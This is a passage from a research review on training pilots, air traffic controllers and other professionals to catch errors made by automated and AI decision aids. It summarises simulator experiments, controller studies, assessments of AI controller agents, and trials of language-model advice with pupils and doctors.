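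The false collision warnings were harder to handle, although most pilots realised that they were spurious. Pilots have to obey the system's instructions within seconds, since a real one may be all that prevents a collision. Following the first false instruction is therefore correct, and an instructor who scored it as a commission error would teach pilots to hesitate. On average, pilots followed 4.5 false instructions before turning the instructions off. Six pilots made avoiding manoeuvres beyond those the system ordered, and two flew back to the departure airport. There was no checklist for a system that keeps giving false warnings, so even pilots who recognised the error had no agreed way to deal with it. An airline can fill this gap with a procedure and some practice.

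Pilots who switched a system off to stop its false warnings would also have lost its true ones. Smith and colleagues describe no genuine alerts in these flights, so the experiment cannot show whether pilots would still have told true warnings from false. One pilot compared the experience to crying wolf. All 30 found the exercise useful, and 28 thought simulator training for such events would be valuable, though these answers should be discounted somewhat because the experimenter asked the questions. Some pilots also warned of *negative training*, in which pilots learn a habit that makes them less safe, in this case ignoring or distrusting their systems.

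The set-up limits the results in other ways. Each pilot flew alone on non-Airbus controls, with the experimenter pressing buttons on request, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. Their biggest complaint was the lack of a second pilot. But nearly all said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft.

### Teaching pilots to resolve a conflict between sources

To recognise an error when two sources disagree, a pilot must notice the conflict and decide which source to believe. *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) suggests how airlines might teach this. Its recommendations draw on a review of 51 publications, a questionnaire answered by 108 pilots, and a simulator experiment that exposed 36 Boeing 737 pilots to conflicting information. The recommendations themselves remain untested.

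Pilots first need to know how each source can go wrong. A traffic display may suddenly show an aircraft 100 feet directly below, though the controller has mentioned no traffic and no aircraft was nearby a moment ago. This is probably a "ghost", the pilot's own aircraft appearing as traffic. A weather display that updates slowly may show rain to the left of the route when the rain has already moved in front of the aircraft. A pilot who knows these weaknesses can tell which source to doubt. But a pilot who applies this knowledge carelessly could dismiss a real aircraft, so an exercise should include some genuine alerts that look like ghosts.

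Carroll and colleagues also advise training pilots to handle missing information. They cite an experiment in which people responded to a missing source almost as they did to one that agreed with the other sources. Many omission errors arise this way. They suggest that pilots play devil's advocate by assuming that the missing source would disagree and asking themselves what they would do then.

In one example, a pilot at an airfield without a control tower hears another pilot report a position 5 miles to the west, but the traffic display shows one aircraft 5 miles to the east and nothing to the west. The other pilot may have said "west" by mistake, or there may be two aircraft, one to the west that the display has missed and one to the east that is not using the radio. A pilot who settles on the first explanation stops looking for the second aircraft. The exercise trains the pilot to keep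 both possibilities open until evidence rules one out.

After these lessons, trainees would meet unexpected but plausible conflicts during practice. Carroll and colleagues base this step partly on the Berlin group's small first training experiment. That experiment is weak support for training airline pilots because it showed better checking but no clear fall in errors. They also report research in which pilots who met conflicting information cross-checked more but felt less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, but it becomes a problem if the pilot delays a go-around while looking for one more source.

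Most training simulators cannot make two cockpit systems disagree. Carroll and colleagues suggest inexpensive substitutes. An instructor can alter the weather report or the notices in the pre-flight papers so that they conflict with later information, or play a controller who reports traffic that the display does not show. Even slides of mocked-up displays would let a class practise deciding which source to believe, though they cannot teach pilots to notice a conflict while flying.

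After a conflict exercise, the instructor would ask trainees which sources they consulted, whether they considered why the sources disagreed, and what they would look at next time. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that pilots imagine acting on each source in turn and compare what would happen if it were wrong. When a runway outline is doubtful, climbing away is clearly the better choice by this comparison.

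### Startle and surprise

Pilots may recognise an error and still handle it badly because the discovery itself disrupts their thinking. Accident reports often blame "startle" and "surprise" as if they were the same. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, and surprise, separate them:

- **Startle** is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a lurch. The heart races and the muscles tense.
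- **Surprise** is the response to something that contradicts what a person expected. It can build slowly, and even the absence of an expected event can cause it.

According to Diarra and colleagues, startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person forms a new understanding of the situation. Between 1994 and 2013, pilots and others filed 902 US incident reports that mentioned surprise and 134 that mentioned startle.

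A silent error by an AI aid does not startle the pilot. The pilot is surprised when the contradiction becomes obvious, and may have little time left by then. The pilots who followed the false descent path had about a minute. If a loud alarm had also startled them at that point, they could have been impaired for most of that minute.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured how much startle and surprise each slow a pilot down. Twenty-six professional pilots flew a light twin-engined aircraft alone in a moving simulator. Each flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a display that went black and a false stall warning. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicks meant the pilot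 had less attention to spare.

Each additional point on a five-point startle scale slowed responses by 49 milliseconds, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings was about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect after Chen and colleagues controlled for startle, the scenario and differences between pilots. The startle effect was small, accounting for less than 3% of the variation that remained. The pilots knew they were in no danger, so startle would probably slow them more in a real emergency.

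Having to fly by hand made a larger difference. The engine failure slowed responses by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after accounting for startle and surprise, and reduced correct answers by about 25 percentage points. This suggests that pilots will have less attention left to work out what went wrong when an AI aid hands back the aircraft in a difficult state than when it only displays bad advice.

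The false stall warning was the experiment's closest equivalent to an erroneous output. A bird strike on a sensor just after take-off set off a continuous alarm and shook the control column, although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots did not need to intervene, yet their responses slowed about as much as in the scenarios where they had to fight the controls. The black display also surprised them, but its effect soon passed. A persistent false alarm may therefore impair a pilot's thinking more than an obvious failure does. Chen and colleagues measured spare attention, but not whether the pilots recognised the warning as false.

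More experienced pilots slowed down less. The slowdown correlated strongly with both flight hours (−0.60) and age, but the experiment didn't test training, so it doesn't show that training would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues recommend stress management and exposure to startling events to build resilience. Landman has suggested methods for analysing a situation step by step. In one such routine, the pilot takes a deep breath, calls out the basic flight readings, forms a hypothesis about the problem and then acts on a plan. Calling out the readings might help against a wrong AI output, because it makes the pilot read the instruments before trying to explain the problem.

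Urgency also seems to matter, although its effect is hard to isolate. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trainees two unexpected events in a simulated Cessna. In one, the main attitude and heading displays failed for 30 seconds. In the other, a gust from behind stalled the aircraft. The trainees strayed 0.45 standard deviations further from their assigned speed, height and heading during the stall, but part of this difference comes from the stall itself, which makes an aircraft lose height whoever is flying it. In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engined aircraft. An engine failure affected them far more than a minor instrument fault, but part of that difference also comes from the event itself.

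Peng and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results on whether unexpectedness alone harms pilots' performance. In one experiment, pilots whose engine failed without warning had a lower landing rate than those who expected the failure, while another experiment found no significant difference. Smith and colleagues cite two more experiments in which pilots struggled to follow familiar stall procedures when the stall came in unexpected conditions. On balance, instructors should not assume that a pilot who handles an announced failure well will handle the same failure unannounced.

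### What pilots expect from an AI aid

Habits that serve pilots well with conventional instruments may not suit AI aids. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots, about automation and AI. The pilots saw no difficulty in monitoring today's systems. They said they looked for departures from the normal range instead of reading every number. One was satisfied as long as hydraulic pressure was in the green band, whether it was 260 or 280 bar, and added that "if any value deviated from normality, there would be a warning anyway."

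This is an efficient way to monitor a system that flags its own faults. It would not catch a runway outline drawn around a taxiway, because the outline has no green band to show that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the pilots' confidence because so much research has found complacency and automation bias. Four interviews cannot show how pilots in general would behave, but they suggest a useful first exercise in which an AI aid is wrong while every indicator stays green.

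The pilots worried more about an aid adding work when a situation becomes complicated than about it failing quietly. They expected it to interrupt with unsuitable suggestions or to need new information typed in when they were busiest. A test of pilots' responses to bad AI advice should therefore include a change of plan, such as a closed runway or a new route, because that is when the aid may be unable to handle the situation and the crew has the least time to check it.

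### Combining briefing and practice

Briefings and unpredictable practice seem to help with different steps. In Skitka's experiment, a briefing made students follow fewer wrong directives but did not help them notice missing ones, and it has shown no benefit among professional crews. Unpredictable practice helped pilots control an aircraft in a surprising situation, where the trouble was already apparent. Neither result shows whether pilots would catch more wrong outputs from an AI aid after a course that used both methods.

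An experiment could answer this with four groups of crews: one would receive the briefing, one would practise with an aid that fails unpredictably, one would do both, and one would spend the same time with an aid that never fails. All the crews would then face a new kind of error among many correct outputs. With about 15 crews in each group, researchers could compare the 30 briefed crews with the 30 unbriefed ones, and make the same comparison for practice. This would be enough to detect a benefit as large as the one Skitka found in students. The experiment would need 120 pilots, four times as many as Smith and colleagues recruited.

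## Simulation experiments with air traffic controllers

A controller manages a whole sector of aircraft and cannot stop any of them, whereas a pilot who doubts a runway outline has only one aircraft to think about and can usually climb away. With 15 aircraft in the sector, there are 105 pairs that could conflict (15 × 14 ÷ 2). Most are obviously harmless, but the controller has to keep reassessing them as aircraft climb, turn and leave, and can easily overlook a pair that the conflict tool misses.

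A controller can check an AI aid's advice against the radar picture, but this takes time. Before approving a descent, a careful controller looks for every aircraft that will be near the new level. If that takes 15 seconds and the aid gives 40 pieces of advice an hour, checking takes ten minutes of every hour, while pilots keep calling.

Recovery depends on what controllers call "the picture", their current knowledge of where each aircraft is and what it will do next. Controllers who have spent an hour approving a tool's answers may have to work out which levels are free before they can safely move any aircraft, whereas those who found the conflicts themselves already know. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from *handover*, in which a person takes over from an AI that has failed or reached its limits. A controller whose conflict tool is wrong may have to do both within a minute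 or two.

### Licensed controllers with imperfect conflict aids

Controllers using an imperfect conflict-detection aid can miss a conflict they would have found without it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers such an aid in simulated "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots share decisions about separation with controllers. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with it.

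Controllers working by hand did better on that conflict, so its difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. But the comparison covers only one conflict, which makes it a weak basis for estimating how often a controller would miss one at work.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an aid that missed conflicts with one that gave false alarms. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect, with a marginal trend towards worse results when it missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms. Controllers also felt more confident about working without the automation after using an imperfect version.

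The two researchers published again in 2010, probably on the same experiment. In *Separation Management*, an FAA review of research on imperfect automation, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated how much each aid in the 2010 paper improved certified controllers' performance compared with manual work. One aid found only 67% of conflicts but gave no false alarms, and it improved performance by a negligible 0.07 standard deviations. The other found every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. It improved performance by a statistically significant 0.49 standard deviations.

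So on average, even an aid that missed a third of conflicts did not leave controllers worse off than having no aid. But an average can hide a serious loss on the conflicts the aid misses. In this invented example, controllers find 90% of all conflicts with or without the aid:

| | Found by hand | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The two-thirds of conflicts that the aid flags | 90% | 98% |
| The third that it misses | 90% | 74% |
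| All conflicts | 90% | 90% |

Controllers overlook 26% of the conflicts that the aid misses, instead of 10%. An employer who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the aid made no difference. Training in error detection should raise the share of these conflicts that controllers catch, currently 74%, so a test of training has to report that share separately.

The same caution applies to aids that propose solutions. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2015), 24 participants worked on conflicts with reliable advice, unreliable advice or none. According to a later FAA report, people did better with either kind of advice than with none, and even the unreliable aid resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time. This is a good reason to have the aid, but it doesn't show how people handled the other 20%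 of cases.

Rein and colleagues reviewed 12 experiments and estimated that an aid has to be right about 65% of the time before people do better with it than without it. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%, and only one experiment used certified controllers. Participants in every experiment had either been warned that the aid was imperfect or experienced its errors in training. The 65% threshold therefore applies to people with some preparation, and it can't be used to determine the effect of that preparation.

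Metzger and Parasuraman, like Rovira and Parasuraman, varied the aid and did not compare ways of training controllers. Their results show why controllers might need training to catch an aid's errors, but not whether that training would work.

### Novices when the automation fails

Experiments with novices can include more people, but some of them have never kept track of real traffic. General Aviation News (2009) reported that the researcher Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the system failed, those with more automation were less able to detect collisions. Her thesis at Texas Tech University, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, calls this the *out-of-the-loop* problem, meaning that people who supervise a fully automated system are less able to do the task by hand after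 it fails.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In 1989, the FAA published a comparison of how well people detected conflicts without a computer aid and with one that occasionally failed to flag them. The researchers expected people with the aid to be less alert and to detect fewer conflicts, but the results did not support this. One possible reason is that participants only had to monitor the traffic, so no other task competed for their attention.

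### Telling people when the aid is unreliable

Telling controllers what percentage of the time an aid is wrong may do more harm than good. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which some people who were told that an aid was 80% reliable agreed with it about 80% of the time. If each decision has two options and people choose at random when to agree, they will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they always follow the aid.

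A conflict tool's reliability is also hard to state as a single number. Rein and colleagues found that the FAA's long-range conflict predictor passed their 65% threshold when they counted all the aircraft pairs for which it correctly gave no alert, but not when they excluded them. Some of these pairs were more than 20 miles apart, and controllers would rarely worry about them. A trainee who is told only the higher figure could easily overestimate how many of the tool's alerts are real.

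Teaching controllers *when* the aid is unreliable seems more useful. Masalonis (2003) tested this with air traffic controllers in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, which is the most direct evidence on training in this field. The controllers looked for conflicts with a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group received a small amount of training beforehand that explained this weakness.

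The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the situations where it was weak, as Masalonis intended, but their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report both real conflicts and conflicts that did not exist. In signal-detection terms, they had lowered their threshold for reporting a conflict without getting better at telling conflicts from safe traffic. This is evidence against the idea that knowing an aid's specific limits improves discrimination, at least when the lesson is short and includes no practice.

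The trained controllers also said that they were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question. This could be a sensible response to the lesson, because a controller who knows that the tool fails when aircraft leave their planned routes has less reason to check it when aircraft stay on them. Masalonis notes that accepting the tool's judgements was usually appropriate. But if the known weaknesses are not the only ones, which is a particular risk with a machine-learning model, a lesson on them could make controllers check less in conditions where the tool fails in ways nobody has identified.

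Masalonis later helped run a similar experiment for the FAA on the work of traffic managers. Woroch and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers with no experience of traffic-management tools and had them reroute flights around storms. In each scenario the volunteers had four minutes to move five flights, choosing among six open routes for each. A route's score depended on weather, congestion and delay. The volunteers could look up these details for any route, but each look-up took three seconds, so looking up every route for every flight would have meant waiting for 90 of the 240 seconds.

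In most scenarios, an aid recommended one or three routes. Half of the volunteers received extra training on how the aid generated its recommendations and when they would be good. All the volunteers also had to report congestion and log messages, and these side tasks were more than twice as frequent in the high-workload scenarios.

The extra training made no difference when workload was low, because volunteers had time to compare routes themselves. When workload was high, the trained group chose better routes. Woroch and colleagues conclude that the training helped people see when they could trust the aid. Knowing an aid's limits can help busy people decide where to direct their attention.

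That is a promising result, but several things limit what it says about catching dangerous errors:

- There were only eight people in each group, and none was a traffic manager or a controller.
- The experiment had four factors, which gives 15 separate effects and interactions to test. One of them could easily look significant by chance.
- The aid's bad advice was mediocre, not unsafe. When it made a single recommendation in its unreliable mode, it chose the second- or third-best of the six routes.

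The two experiments also had different results on whether such training improves performance. Controllers may already have known how to detect conflicts, leaving less for the training to improve, or the volunteers may have benefited because their lesson was longer and interactive. Neither experiment had trainees practise with one kind of error and then face another.

### Learning to control by hand first

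Another choice for training colleges is whether students should learn to find and resolve conflicts by hand before they use automated tools. NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic control, made this choice more pressing because it planned to handle more traffic through automation. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, Borst, Visser and colleagues describe a fear in aviation that more intelligent support will erode controllers' hands-on skills and expertise. They expect training to become critical for preserving those skills and for helping controllers understand the reasoning behind the automation.

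The case for starting by hand is that students learn to recognise conflicts before a tool flags them. They can then check the tool's output against their own judgement, and manage the traffic with the tool switched off. The basic course at NATS works roughly like this. The case for introducing the tools early is that course time is limited and the job is changing. Students who spend months learning to scan every pair of aircraft may scan too slowly for the amount of traffic controllers are expected to handle with automation. Students also need practice in checking a tool while they use it, which manual exercises cannot provide.

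Sethumadhavan's experiment cannot settle this because she varied how much automation people had, not the order in which they learned. A fair comparison would train two groups of students for the same total hours, one by hand first and the other with the tools from the start, and then have the tools miss a conflict for both groups. The test should also require students to resolve the conflict by hand, because they could notice it but resolve it badly.

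A quicker approach is to measure people's manual skill and see whether it predicts how they respond to a failure. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first asking participants to judge whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict. Even a strong correlation would not show that manual training helps, because people who judge conflicts well may just be more attentive. In that case, an employer would gain more from selecting such people than from extending the course.

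### Advice from machine learning

European researchers have tested machine-learned conflict advice with working controllers, mainly to find out what makes them accept it. The EU-funded project MAHALO built a prototype that detects conflicts and proposes solutions. Its researchers studied how the advice's transparency and *conformance* (how closely it matches the way a particular controller would solve the problem) affect controllers' understanding, trust, workload and performance. Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) had already explored conformance in an earlier European project, MUFASA.

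In MAHALO's main simulations, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 controllers resolve conflicts in en-route traffic using advice from the aid. (The project's guidelines paper, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, reports 35 operational controllers in two EU countries.) Conformance affected how well controllers resolved conflicts, whether they accepted the advice and how they rated it.

The work by Hilburn and colleagues is some of the most relevant evidence on how licensed controllers treat AI advice, but it does not measure how well they catch errors. It varied the style of the advice and how much the aid explained, but did not compare correct advice with deliberately wrong advice, or trained controllers with untrained ones. The rejection count also does not distinguish controllers who spot a real danger from those who reject a sound solution because it looks unfamiliar.

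If controllers judge advice partly by its style, personalising it could make errors harder to catch. Suppose a controller usually solves crossing conflicts by descending the eastbound aircraft. An aid that has learned this habit will suggest a descent. If the aid has overlooked an aircraft at the lower level, the controller may still approve the descent quickly because it is what they would have done anyway. An instructor can test for this by making some of the wrong advice conventional and some of the correct advice unusual, so that trainees can't score well just by rejecting anything that looks odd.

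In HAIKU's assistant for remote airport towers, the AI carries out routine tasks and the controller steps in when something abnormal happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that the project tried out 165 design requirements on this prototype and two cockpit aids. This work can reveal a missing control or an unclear display before the tool enters service, but it does not compare ways of preparing controllers for the AI's own mistakes.

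### Instructors who judged AI controllers

In Project Bluebird, experts assessed AI agents as if they were trainees. Carvell and colleagues ran the tests in January and August 2025 and published the results in January 2026. The agents controlled simulated traffic themselves, rather than advising anyone, while an instructor watched. Each assessment consisted of three 30-minute examination exercises, and the instructor wrote a report on each one. A separate assessor then read the reports together and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each area.

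Neither agent passed. In the first round, Falcon, which searches for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules based on interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in all four areas. The written comments were specific enough to act on. For example, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft under Hawk's control had not reached the heights agreed with the next sector. After the developers revised Hawk, every aircraft reached its agreed height in the August test, and Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

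The safety grades are the most interesting result for training. Neither agent let aircraft come too close together in the exercises, so both would have scored perfectly on a simple count of lost separations. The assessors still failed them because some instructions kept aircraft safe only if everything went as predicted. A slow pilot or a change in the wind could have caused a conflict. The assessors recognised poor control before it had visible consequences, as a controller supervising an AI aid needs to do.

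Carvell and colleagues also found that instructors who graded the same recorded runs agreed about as closely on AI agents as on human trainees. This agreement does not show that their grades were accurate, because seven instructors with the same training could all overlook the same error. The recordings also contained no planted errors, so we cannot calculate how many errors the instructors missed.

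Some of the low grades may also reflect unfamiliar style. Carvell and colleagues say that Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling partly because its solutions looked more like the techniques instructors teach. Predictable technique is valuable because other controllers have to work with the result, but a low grade for an unusual solution does not show that the solution was unsafe. Machine-learned agents could behave in even less familiar ways than these two.

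The instructors also had an easier job than a working controller would, because they knew they were there to find faults and had no traffic of their own to manage. The trial did not measure how quickly they noticed a problem or whether they could have taken over in time. It also did not compare instructors with less experienced controllers, so it cannot show how much of their skill came from training.

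Before accepting advice, trainees could apply their instructors' standard and ask whether the aircraft would stay safe if nobody issued another instruction. To answer, they would have to look for other traffic at the new level, even though the aid has solved the conflict it flagged. NATS already teaches trainees to apply this standard to their own instructions, but Carvell and colleagues did not test whether trainees would apply it to an AI's advice when the frequency is busy.

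## Trials with machine-learning and language-model aids in other work

Researchers have hardly begun to compare how trained and untrained pilots or controllers handle errors from a machine-learned aid. The closest controlled evidence comes from schools, medicine and online experiments. It covers three kinds of training: general lessons on how AI works and why it makes mistakes, examples of where one particular system goes wrong, and practice with feedback, in which trainees accept or reject outputs and then find out which were wrong. Many courses mix the three, so it can be hard to tell which part helped.

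### General lessons about AI

Reading about AI's weaknesses does not seem to be enough to stop people from following its wrong advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, the students who read the text used correct advice less.

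Later versions of ChatGPT would probably make fewer mistakes on such puzzles, but the students' response to wrong answers is what matters for training. They became more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much like the controllers in Masalonis's experiment after their short lesson. The lack of a second source does not obviously explain this, since anyone can check a maths puzzle by working it out.

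A longer lesson that included practice had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Of the 116 pupils in the final sample, 76 had attended. They learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt if necessary.

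Two days later, all the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of three of the prompts without telling the pupils.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts rejected | 25.6% | 20.8% |
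| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. This looks like improved discrimination, but the test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones was not statistically significant.

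The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were the less committed ones, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Rejecting a badly worded question is also easier than rejecting a convincing wrong answer. Still, pupils seem to have learned a habit of checking in the workshop and applied it to problems they had not practised. Questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did, which is another reason for instructors to watch behaviour instead of asking about trust.

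### Doctors who had taken an AI course

The trial closest to professional work involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

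Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside the usual references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

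Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The adjusted gap in the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gaps on those cases were 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for first-choice diagnoses.

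So doctors can still show considerable automation bias after a 20-hour course. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced this bias, because every doctor had taken the course. The main scores also do not measure how often doctors rejected correct recommendations.

A later trial kept the training and added help during the task. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light showing how accurate its advice on each case was likely to be. Three language models from different developers supplied the ratings behind the light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations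 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, since only it singled out particular cases, but the trial tested the two cues together. The trial suggests that even trained professionals benefit from a prompt about *which* output to check. An aviation designer could build a similar monitor, but if every model made the same mistake, the light would stay green and make the error harder to catch.

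### Examples of a system's own failures

People who know where a system fails may not need a reliability signal on every output. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people where an AI fails, using a small set of examples chosen by a computer program. The AI was simulated and the work predates modern chatbots, so the results are out of date as evidence about AI. But simulator instructors still face the problem the paper tackled, which is choosing which failures to show when there is time for only a few.

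They start from a simple rule about when a person should leave a case to the aid:

rely on the aid if the person's expected error ≥ the aid's expected error

The researchers assume that a trainee facing a new case recalls similar examples and follows the lesson most of them taught, or falls back on old habits if none is similar. The program picks examples one at a time, choosing whichever would prevent the most errors across a large set of past cases.

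In a computer simulation with 30 examples, this brought an imaginary trainee's accuracy to within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible. The gap grew to 13.5 points when the program had no information about which cases the trainee found hard. Instructors therefore need to know where trainees go wrong as well as where the aid does, so that they don't waste simulator time on failures every controller would catch unaided.

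Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 online workers in three equal groups, who answered questions about short passages of text. Workers could write their own answer to each question or press a button to leave the question to the AI. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, and it was wrong on eight of the 15 test questions.

The taught group first worked through nine examples, in a session lasting about 20 minutes overall. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related questions, one where they should rely on the AI and one where they should not. They then wrote down a rule, which they could reread during the test. The untaught group went straight to the test. Unlike the taught group, they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

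| | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 100 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of the AI's wrong answers that people used | about 51% | about 39% |
| Share of the AI's right answers that people did not use | about 40% | about 39% |

The last two rows are estimated from the published averages. Teaching helped people choose which questions to answer themselves, but they also used more of the AI's wrong answers, so they gained nothing overall. Part of the untaught group's advantage in the third row may come from seeing the AI's answers.

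Extra practice probably doesn't explain the better score on questions people answered themselves. The third group also answered nine questions with feedback, but their examples came from a different method and lacked the pairs of related questions. They scored 56.9 on the questions they answered themselves, about the same as the untaught group.

Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote rules that named the right topics. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and the rest scored 53.5. Careful readers may have been better at both writing rules and answering the questions, so the gap does not prove that the rules helped. Even so, instructors could quickly find out which trainees had learned a wrong rule by asking them to state it.

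The teaching examples covered nine of the AI's 11 topics. On the questions they left to the AI, taught workers scored 51.4 on the topics they had studied and 43.0 on the other two. The samples were too small to be sure of the difference, but its direction is what the Berlin experiments would suggest.

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI because the real model they first examined had only a few small areas of error. This could be a problem for any course that teaches from examples of failure, because as an aid improves, its remaining errors may become too scattered to summarise in a rule like "doubt it when the sun is low".

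Showing people a system's failures can also simply discourage them from using it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes a 234-person experiment in which the training consisted of debugging, or critically examining the AI's performance to find its faults. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the AI. Instead, people relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

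### Practice with feedback

Feedback can matter more than experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, chosen because most people find them hard. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, the assigned answers were all right, half right or all wrong. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much people relied on the model.

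When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, which Jones and colleagues do not count as a real difference. People who got no feedback had learned nothing about the wrong assistant's reliability after four conversations with it.

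Feedback taught participants how good the assistant was, but apparently not how to recognise a wrong answer. In the first experiment, with 123 psychology students, the assistant's last answer could be true or false regardless of its record. After four correct answers, the assistant was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. It moved students' confidence towards its position by about 45 points on average, and by about 46 points when that position was false. Each student was also discussing the question they had felt least sure about, so they had little knowledge of their own to set against the assistant's argument.

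The experiment also did not find a reliable difference between how much people trusted an assistant that had been wrong every time and one that had been wrong half the time. Pilots will have to make much finer judgements about an aid that is nearly always right. An instructor who reveals only whether the aid was right may therefore teach trainees to trust or distrust it as a whole. To teach them to judge individual outputs, the instructor also has to show what evidence distinguished a wrong output from a correct one.

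### How far the results apply to aviation

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Aviation differs from these trials on all three, but not all of these differences make errors harder to catch.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the pupils had 15 minutes per problem. The pilots who met a false descent path in Smith and colleagues' experiment had about a minute left when they broke off the approach. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks rather than advice given during a live consultation. The workshop strengthened the habit of asking follow-up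 questions, but that habit is of little use to a pilot on short final approach.

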